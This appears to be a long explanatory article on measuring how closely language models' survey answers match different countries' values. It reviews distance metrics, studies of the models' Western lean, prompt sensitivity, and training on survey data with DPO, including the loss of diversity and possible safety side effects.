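Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers in order, $p_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$, and $q_k$ is the model's share. The simplest measure is the gap between the two averages. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k-q_k|$$

Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far those answers would have to move. With $P_k$ and $Q_k$ as the shares who give answer $k$ or a lower one, it is

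$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|P_k-Q_k|$$

Dividing by $K-1$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Durmus and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $m_k = (p_k+q_k)/2$:

$$JS = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}}$$

In this example, people split 30/40/30 over three answers. The table compares these people with three imaginary models. The gap between averages is also rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

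| Model's answers | Gap between averages | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Half lowest, half highest | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Always the lowest | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Comparing averages gives the first two models a perfect score, although 60% of the first one's answers and 40% of the second one's would have to change to match the population's. Wasserstein distance suits ordered answers because it treats moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a smaller change than moving to "strongly disagree". Total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance ignore order, so they suit questions such as which party people prefer. For a yes-or-no item such as obedience, the difference in averages, Wasserstein distance and total variation are identical. If 40% of people choose obedience and the model never does,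 all three are 0.40.

Wightman and colleagues instead scored how close the model's most common answer was to each individual's:

$$A = 1-\frac{|a_{\text{person}}-a_{\text{model}}|}{K}$$

They averaged this over all questions. The average is a reasonable measure of how well one fixed answer suits the people who receive it, but it favors models that choose middle answers. In the 30/40/30 example, a model that always picks the middle averages 0.80, while one that answers at random in the population's own proportions would average only 0.72 if every answer counted. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708), were also the two that Wightman and colleagues singled out for tending to answer at the midpoint. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that they are closer to Europeans' values than GPT-5.5 (0.581) is.

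High scores can also be easy to get. A model that picks each of the three answers with equal probability has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.03 from the 30/40/30 population, which Liu and colleagues would report as an alignment of 0.97. They therefore use the average of all countries' answers as a benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 for Chile, one of its best results, but the worldwide average fits Chile even better.

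*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' profiles of different countries were very close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. Such profiles are never very far from any country's survey results, but they barely distinguish one country from another. If a model has to represent many countries, its developer should therefore measure its distance from each one and also check whether it reproduces the differences between them.

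### The Western lean

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model on 2,556 questions from the WVS and Pew Research Center. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model was also much more certain than people are. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

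Other early studies had similar results. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked five GPT models the ten questions used for the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, and the answers placed the models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to MacAndrew's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), Mohammad Atari and colleagues at Harvard also used WVS questions in their study *Which Humans?* and found that models were closest to Western societies.

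*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map test with twelve models, most of them small. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map. All ten were on the self-expression side, but on the other axis six were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Calling these models "Western" therefore hides a lot of variation in their answers about religion, authority and national pride.

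The cause of the lean remains uncertain, but it doesn't seem to be the developer's home country. Four of the ten models were Chinese, and Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, also Chinese, was closer to the United States and Chile than to China. Tao and colleagues attributed the lean to training data. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that gives a decisive role to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. But when Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they saw no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

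### Newer models and 50,000 Europeans

In a more recent study, Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, surveyed in 2023 and 2024. The models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians. The scores for these two groups differed by 0.09, equivalent to about one point per question on a scale from 0 to 10.

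Within this mostly European population, the models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. They were also 0.05 closer to Protestants than to Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians. Some of this religious gap probably comes from questions about gay rights and gender equality, which most models refused to answer or answered in favour of equal rights. A developer trying to reduce the gap would need to look at those questions separately, because reducing it might mean making the model less supportive of equal rights.

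Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individuals' scores. That was at least as much as 15 other characteristics combined, including age, education, income and religion. Reweighting each sample to have the same mix of people also hardly changed the differences between countries. Bulgarians' low scores are therefore not mainly due to, for example, Bulgaria having fewer graduates.

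These percentages are higher than the share of variation that country explains on most single questions. One likely reason is that each person's score averages out the noise in dozens of answers. The result also depends on which questions are used. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 Schwartz portraits, country explained much less for most of the models. A developer worried about fairness between countries should therefore look first at practical opinions, such as views on adoption by gay couples, where a single default is more likely to suit one country better than another.

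### Telling the model where someone lives

A model that leans Western by default might still adapt when the prompt indicates the user's country. Wedgwood and colleagues tested this on four models in thirteen combinations of language and country, including Spanish in Mexico and Arabic in Egypt. They compared three ways of mentioning the country against asking in the local language without mentioning it. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to those of local respondents, compared with asking the same question in English with no country mentioned.

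| Model | Local language only | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How do you think someone from X would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the models. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable with single answers, since even the best single answer to the 30/40/30 question has a distance of 0.30.

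Of these prompts, "I am from X" is the closest to what a real user might write, and it had little effect on accuracy. It moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to the country's, so most of the movement was in an unhelpful direction or cancelled out. The forecast prompt instead measures how well the model can predict a country's opinions. A model can correctly predict that most Egyptians consider God very important without giving that answer as its own, which is the right behaviour for many requests.

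The accuracy of the models' forecasts was also uneven. Forecasts improved most over default answers on religion, and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, where people's answers differ sharply from those defaults. They were poor on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust institutions and missed the high level of trust in China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, Qwen's forecasts were further from the public's answers than its defaults were. Specialised regional models did no better overall. When Jais, an Arabic model, was asked to forecast Arab respondents' answers, its forecasts were further from those answers than its defaults were.

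A prompt can also replace a Western default with a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%. Only about 31% of Russians chose that answer, the same share as in the United States. At least 43% of the model's answers would have to change to match the Russians'.

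Researchers disagree about whether asking a model questions in a population's language brings its answers closer to that population's. Durmus and colleagues found that asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages, and Wedgwood and colleagues found little or no benefit. Liu and colleagues found that switching to the local language helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, it raised the average score from 0.812 to 0.837, about as much as telling the model in English to pretend to be Chinese. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, which may explain the difference, because a model asked for percentages in Chinese could estimate Chinese opinion. If so, their result is weak evidence about the advice a Chinese speaker would receive.

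### When the wording changes the score

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that many of these measurements are too unstable to support claims about a model's culture. They gave five models 180 questions with four-point answer scales, then reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The average shift in the models' answers was often larger than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of a point on a four-point scale. Changing the order of the options could therefore make a model seem closer to a different country.

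They also had models judge pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. The effect of role is less worrying, since a career coach may have good reason to want different things from a letter than a hiring manager does.

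Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. They found unequal preferences when they made the model choose between countries. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The unequal valuations may still matter if a real task forces a choice, but they poorly describe what the model does when it can treat people equally.

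Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure the problem for each model and question. They calculated

$$NSR = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of a model's answers over repeated runs, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over 30 wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation between models. The noise exceeded the signal in 49 of 117 cases. Switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

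The name $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is a little misleading because the quantity measures differences between models, not between countries. If all twelve models gave almost the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer were far from Nigeria's. A high ratio is therefore a reason not to rank the models, but it doesn't prove that a model's distance from a country is illusory. Nguyen and Ahmad themselves found that the lean towards self-expression persisted.

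Liu and colleagues responded more directly by shuffling the answer options, cutting the number of examples in the prompt and changing the percentages in those examples. Each model's country scores still correlated at 0.966 or more with its original scores. The correlation can stay high even if individual answers shift, since the same countries can stay closest while every distance changes. Some of the stability also comes from the countries themselves, because a country with unusual opinions will be far from almost any model, including one that answers at random. A stable ranking therefore isn't enough to show that a model has stable values.

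Wightman and colleagues' results fit this reading. When they allowed for variation in the models' answers as well as in the survey sample, the overall scores changed considerably, but the main differences between groups remained. The evidence supports fairly broad statements, such as that these models are closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians, but not precise ones, such as that a model sits between Canada and New Zealand on the cultural map. Khan and colleagues also don't reject surveys altogether. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before testing and invite others to try to overturn the results.

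People's answers depend on wording too, as the differing results on strong leaders suggest. Survey organisations handle this by asking everyone the same question in the same way. That works less well for models, because a change of tone may strongly affect one model and hardly affect another. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, the most sensitive model moved more than twenty times as far as the least sensitive. A developer should choose a range of wordings before seeing any results, report the spread of results, and treat a difference between two models as real only if it holds across most of the wordings.

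### Whether a model's answers mean the same thing

Even when a model's survey answers are perfectly stable, they may not measure what a person's answers measure. Durmus and colleagues warn that nobody designed these surveys for language models, which limits what the answers can show. Three of the ten questions behind the cultural map are about the respondent's happiness, national pride and willingness to sign a petition, but a model has no nationality to be proud of. The usual test avoids this problem by telling the model that it is an average or typical human being, so the resulting position describes a person the model has made up. If that person resembles a Canadian, the model has a narrow idea of the average human, but it won't necessarily give advice that reflects Canadian values.

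A model may also have learned the survey itself during training. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because models have probably seen the WVS questions, the published results and papers about testing AI with them. The European survey is also public, so choosing it only reduces the problem. Results from the WVS's eighth wave would be a better test of forecasting if researchers used models trained before those results came out.

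Measurement invariance tests compare groups of people and have no obvious equivalent for a single model. Answers from a thousand runs of a model vary because of chance and wording, while answers from a thousand people also reflect their different upbringings. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier work in which models' answers varied less than people's and did not reproduce the usual links between psychological measures. For example, a model could match the percentages of people who accept divorce and abortion without reproducing the tendency of people who accept one to accept the other.

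A model's distance from a surveyed population may not be a fault. Shen and colleagues asked 112 people in seven countries which values mattered when AI helped with healthcare, education, writing or public services. Participants considered ambition, wealth and enjoying life irrelevant to AI, and many wanted it to stay neutral and under human control. A model that rates wealth as unimportant is far from many people's own values but close to what these participants wanted from it. The models agreed least with participants in India, but the study had only 16 people per country, so this is at most a reason to run a larger study there.

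### From survey answers to advice

Developers mostly care about distance because they want to know how a model will treat users, but multiple-choice answers can predict this poorly. When Durmus and colleagues let their model write freely about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and then added that, as an AI system, it did not make moral judgements. A researcher would count this as a moderate opinion even though a user would read it as a refusal to give one.

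Khan and colleagues' cover-letter task is closer to real use than a survey is, but they didn't check whether a model's survey answers predicted which letter it chose. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not represent how models normally behave, and call for more realistic tests. Until researchers directly compare models' survey answers with their behavior in realistic tasks, a small survey distance is weak evidence that a model's advice will suit the people surveyed.

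A developer could make that comparison for obedience by collecting a few hundred requests from parents, such as the one about the nine-year-old who argues over every rule. People in the country concerned would rate each model's reply from 1 (let the child argue) to 5 (insist on obedience), without knowing which model wrote it. The developer could then see whether models that choose obedience on the survey card also recommend it to parents, and do the same for divorce, religion and other subjects. The test should include requests that don't mention values, because even advice on getting a child to bed on time reflects a view of how far children should obey.

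## Training a model on survey answers

When a model's answers are far from those of the population a developer wants it to follow, the developer can try to close the gap through training. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the effect lasts without anyone mentioning a country in the prompt. But models learn from example replies, so the developer has to turn survey answers, such as a tick next to "obedience" on a card, into replies. The PLURAL dataset shows how much guesswork that takes.

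### From a survey answer to a pair of replies

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the 59 groups of survey questions by type of belief. Two of the researchers labelled every group separately, and although they used the same definitions, they agreed on only 79.7% of the groups. The team kept the 35 groups that at least one of the two had labelled as being about conduct and added six more after a review, for a total of 41.

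They sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. The samples may still not match each country's opinions, since a random sample of 100 can be off by nearly 10 percentage points.

The language model that turned the answers into requests and replies also received each person's background, and it wrote five examples per group of questions. Each example had a preferred reply, which fitted the person's answers, and a rejected one. Agarwal and colleagues told the model to "take sides" and not to sound neutral. They used a second prompt to expand the replies to the length of a normal assistant's answer. They picked at random among three models to avoid copying the habits of one, and kept everything in English. They put the total at about 500,000 examples, although five examples for each of 41 groups of questions and 2,000 people would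 come to 410,000.

One training example is based on a Brazilian woman in her fifties. In it, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it and suggests reporting the hazards through official channels, while the rejected reply argues for striking. The woman had presumably told an interviewer that she would never join an unofficial strike, and the preferred reply is a language model's guess about what she would want an AI to say.

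### Direct preference optimization

Agarwal and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each request, DPO makes the preferred reply more probable than it was in the original model, and the rejected reply less probable, in relation to each other. No one writes a rule such as "favour obedience". The model picks up whatever distinguishes preferred from rejected replies across thousands of pairs. Training tries to reduce this quantity:

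$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_+$ the preferred reply and $y_-$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability of a reply under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the original model, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting $\beta$, 0.1 here, controls how close the model stays to the original, with a smaller value letting it move further. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket equals log 4 and $L$ falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

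They trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using about 18,000 examples for each. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each country.

### Closer to GLOBE, but closer to each other too

To test the result, Agarwal and colleagues gave each model 900 everyday dilemmas, 100 for each of GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average on each dimension with the country's GLOBE score. Training reduced the average error in all five countries. The smallest reduction was 15.7%, in Japan, and the largest was 27.7%, in India, where the error fell from 1.304 points to 0.943. Telling the original model which country the user was from reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

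The survey answers themselves seem to help. When Agarwal and colleagues trained on about 5,000 examples based on real Indian respondents, the error fell by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the same number of examples written for invented Indian personas. The gains were smaller in two other models, at 6.7% and 6.0% for Brazil, though the researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings for those models.

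The remaining error is large. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differ from one another by only 0.494 points on average, so a model that perfectly reproduced one of the other four countries' profiles would probably be closer to India's than the India-trained model is.

The five trained models also differ from one another by only 0.089 points, 18% of the spread between the countries. Swapping one country's model for another's would therefore change the error by at most 0.089 on average, while India's error fell by 0.361. Most of India's improvement probably came from a shift that all five models share. A developer should test every country's model against every country's profile, because a lower error for India alone doesn't distinguish a shared shift from one specific to India.

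### Typical of the country or wanted by the user

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 raters in India, Brazil and Japan. Of these, 104 compared replies from their country's trained model with replies from the original model, without knowing which was which. They chose the trained model 66% of the time overall (72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil). The result in Brazil wasn't statistically distinguishable from chance.

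The question was "Which response is more typical of values commonly held in [Country]?" One dilemma shown to Japanese raters concerned a senior job that would mean competing with colleagues. A rater could consider not applying typically Japanese and still want an assistant that encourages her to apply. One Japanese rater wrote that their society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

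The raters said which reply better matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't report the results, because they considered the samples too small to represent a country's opinion. Those answers would have been more useful to a developer than the ones reported, because even a small sample could show whether people who call a reply typical also want it.

The 66% also comes from unusual prompts, because Agarwal and colleagues chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. As they point out, this doesn't favour either model, but it makes the difference easier to see than in ordinary use. The raters weren't typical of their countries either. Of the 68 in India, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men.

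### Asking people about replies directly

A developer can show people replies instead of guessing which ones they would prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records how 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers rated replies from different models. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study on personalised training, reports that these crowdworkers came from 75 countries and first wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. They then wrote their own requests and rated up to four replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". These are direct judgements of AI replies, but PRISM has few participants from most countries. Agarwal and colleagues count nine from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

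People can also choose only from the replies they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies written to reflect different positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all gave replies that were secular and self-expressive on average, and these replies covered only 41% of people's preferences.

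Suppose all four replies to the parent of the argumentative nine-year-old recommend letting the child argue. A parent who wants obedience still has to pick one of them, and the data will show a preference for leniency. Researchers usually draw the replies independently from a model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that only 15% of sets drawn this way contained a traditional reply. Asking for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

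The difference carried over into training. Models trained on the usual sets barely moved towards the target, whichever of the map's four ends the researchers chose. Models whose weights they retrained on the varied sets beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. In these experiments, a language model stood in for the person choosing and also acted as the judge, so the results show what a model can learn from the data, not what people want it to learn.

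Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used varied sets of replies to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same replies, so a developer can see how divided they were instead of assuming one person's choice is right.

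Agarwal and colleagues report that training on Community Alignment reduced the GLOBE error moderately in India and not at all in Brazil, despite using more examples than PLURAL. Their other 72 raters chose the PLURAL-trained model over the one trained on Community Alignment 57% of the time, but the overall difference wasn't significant. Both tests measure how typical a reply is, so they don't show which dataset produces replies that users prefer. PLURAL's main advantage is its reach, since paying people $28 to $90 an hour to judge replies, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did, would be expensive in 92 countries.

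A developer could combine the two by using the survey to find topics that divide a country, then asking a representative sample of its people to compare replies on those topics.

### Training on people who agree

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to get around disagreement within countries by using smaller groups. They grouped World Values Survey (WVS) respondents who matched on eleven characteristics, including country, age, religion, education and income. They kept a group's answer to a question only if everyone in the group agreed. If two people in a group disagreed about whether gay couples make good parents, for example, the researchers discarded both answers as noise.

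Zhu and colleagues call the remaining data "high-consensus", but only 32.8% of their samples shared a profile with anyone else. The other two-thirds were groups of one, where no disagreement was possible. The model therefore learned mostly from individuals, whose answers may not represent other people with the same profile.

In training, the model read a profile and a question, reasoned about how the two might be connected, and chose an answer. It did this eight times for each question. Correct answers earned a point, and there was a small reward for using the right format. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

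After this training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, correctly predicted 48.6% of answers for profiles it hadn't seen. Without the training, GPT-4o predicted 48.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted 45.1%. Qwen3-8B did worst on the questions that divided people most. Its results were erratic on topics not covered in training. Accuracy rose by 13 points on confidence in the courts and by 0.5 points on independence as a quality in children, didn't change on hard work as a quality in children, and fell by 6 points on trust in strangers.

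Training a model on survey answers is better suited to simulating survey respondents than to giving advice. A model can correctly predict how a widowed Russian pensioner would answer a question about happiness without having learned how to help her.

### Matching better and varying less

A model's answers can move closer to people's on average while losing the differences between people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured both effects in six small models. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to reproduce the WVS answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, then had the models answer as other respondents from those countries.

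All six models matched people better after training, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, but their diversity scores fell sharply. The diversity score is the average difference between the answers a model gives for people from different countries, and it is zero if every answer is the same.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Most common human answer before (%) | Most common human answer after (%) |
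|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 40.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 40.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 41.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 40.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 38.5 | 52.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40.2 | 54.8 |
| People | 37.9 | – | 50.0 | – |

The last two columns show how often a model gave the most common answer among people. After training, five of the six models gave it more often than people did.

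With ordinary scoring, a model that always gives the majority answer gets a higher score than one that answers in the population's proportions, because it agrees with more people.

DPO pushes even harder towards the majority. Suppose 60% of a country's people prefer a lenient reply to the parent and 40% a strict one, and the original model gives each equally often. If DPO ran to completion on their choices, the odds of a lenient reply would be

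$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.40}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

to 1, so the model would be lenient 98% of the time. In a country split 80–20, the odds would be about a million to one. The two models would be almost indistinguishable, although twice as many people want strictness in the first country as in the second.

Real training stops well short of this but moves in the same direction. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies would instead settle at 60–40. This may be why it preserved up to 30% of the spread between countries when Agarwal and colleagues tried it on PLURAL, compared with 18% for DPO.

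The figures in *Aligned but Flattened* overstate the problem in one respect. Zhang, Xu and Zhang always recorded the model's single most probable answer, so even a model that had perfectly learned every split in people's answers would fall short of the human score of 37.9. The comparison with the same models before training is fairer, though some of the variety in their earlier answers may have been inaccurate.

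Some of the collapse was plainly a mistake. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat". Nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time, which was neither the majority view nor the answer that would have scored best.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang also looked at the group of Nigerians whom the models matched worst. Training lowered the match for this group in three models and raised it in the other three. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. When they left the American and Australian data out of training, the match fell in all six models. A developer should therefore report a model's diversity and its results for the worst-served groups alongside the average match. It should also sample many replies to each request.

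### Improving one group at another's expense

Training a model directly on the groups it serves worst can move the problem elsewhere. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele asked models to rate how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10, answering as 63 types of people defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education.

Researchers took the five groups of people that a Polish model, Bielik-11B, matched worst, all of them American, and trained the model on those groups' most common answers to other, non-religious questions. The gap between the model's answers and theirs fell by 16.8% on average. It also fell by 10.4% for Slovaks, whose answers resemble Americans', but rose by 50.2% for Chinese people, most of whom say God is unimportant. After training, the model rated God as more important when answering for almost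 every group, and the five groups it matched worst were all Chinese.

The average change across the 58 other types wasn't statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the damage. With a smaller Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, the same method increased the distance for four of the five types it was supposed to help. These results come from one question in three countries, and results may differ on other subjects. They are still enough reason to compare results before and after training for every group, including those the training didn't target.

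### Checking for other failures

Agarwal and colleagues found that the variety within each country largely survived when they turned survey answers into replies, so checking the dataset alone won't show whether a model became stereotyped in training. A better test is to give the Japan-trained model requests from users who have stated an unusual preference. If a woman says she enjoys competition and wants the senior job, the model should help her apply rather than urge her to put harmony first.

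Agarwal and colleagues read 50 of PLURAL's examples and judged 49 to be faithful to the respondent's answers. Even a 2% error rate would mean thousands of bad examples in the full dataset. They also noticed invented details that didn't fit the country, such as Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. People from each country should check a much larger random sample against the original answers, looking for both wrong names and advice that the answers don't support.

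PLURAL's answers date from 2017 to 2022, so some may no longer match public opinion. Developers can store the survey year with every example, test the model on answers from the newest wave, and retrain the model or drop a topic when its answers no longer match. They should start with topics on which opinion changes quickly, such as homosexuality.

A very large training dataset can rest on a weak survey. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) started with an online survey of 205 Sri Lankans and kept the 40 values that more than half of them endorsed. It then used a language model to write about 150,000 training examples from news stories, each presenting a situation as supporting one of those values. With 205 respondents, the usual margin of error is about 7 points even for a random sample, so a value with 53% support in the survey may not have majority support among Sri Lankans.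 The training examples still present it as positively as a value that nearly everyone holds.

Generating more examples doesn't reduce this error. Muthugala and colleagues could estimate its effect by redrawing the 205 respondents at random many times and checking which values drop out, but only a better sample would show whether people who answer online surveys differ from other Sri Lankans. Where people may be afraid to answer honestly, the developer needs to check the survey answers before generating examples from them.

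So far, training a model on survey answers seems to weaken its general ability only slightly, if at all. Agarwal and colleagues tested their Brazilian adapter on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and its score rose from 63.2% to 63.7%. Zhu and colleagues found changes of less than half a percentage point on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Each country's model needs its own check, since one adapter's result doesn't cover the others.

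**Weaker safety.** Training on survey answers could make a model less safe, and none of these tests measures that. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately kept every view from the survey in PLURAL, so if a respondent thought that bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to jobs than women, the dataset contains preferred replies arguing for that. The GLOBE scores for gender equality barely changed after training, and they suggest that the original model's safety training may have limited the change. Developers shouldn't rely on this. They can remove examples in which the preferred reply would harm or restrict someone else, then run the same tests for discrimination and dangerous advice before and after training. Those tests should include the father in Lahore who wants to stop his daughter from taking a job, because a model that has learned to give typical answers may be more willing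 to help him.
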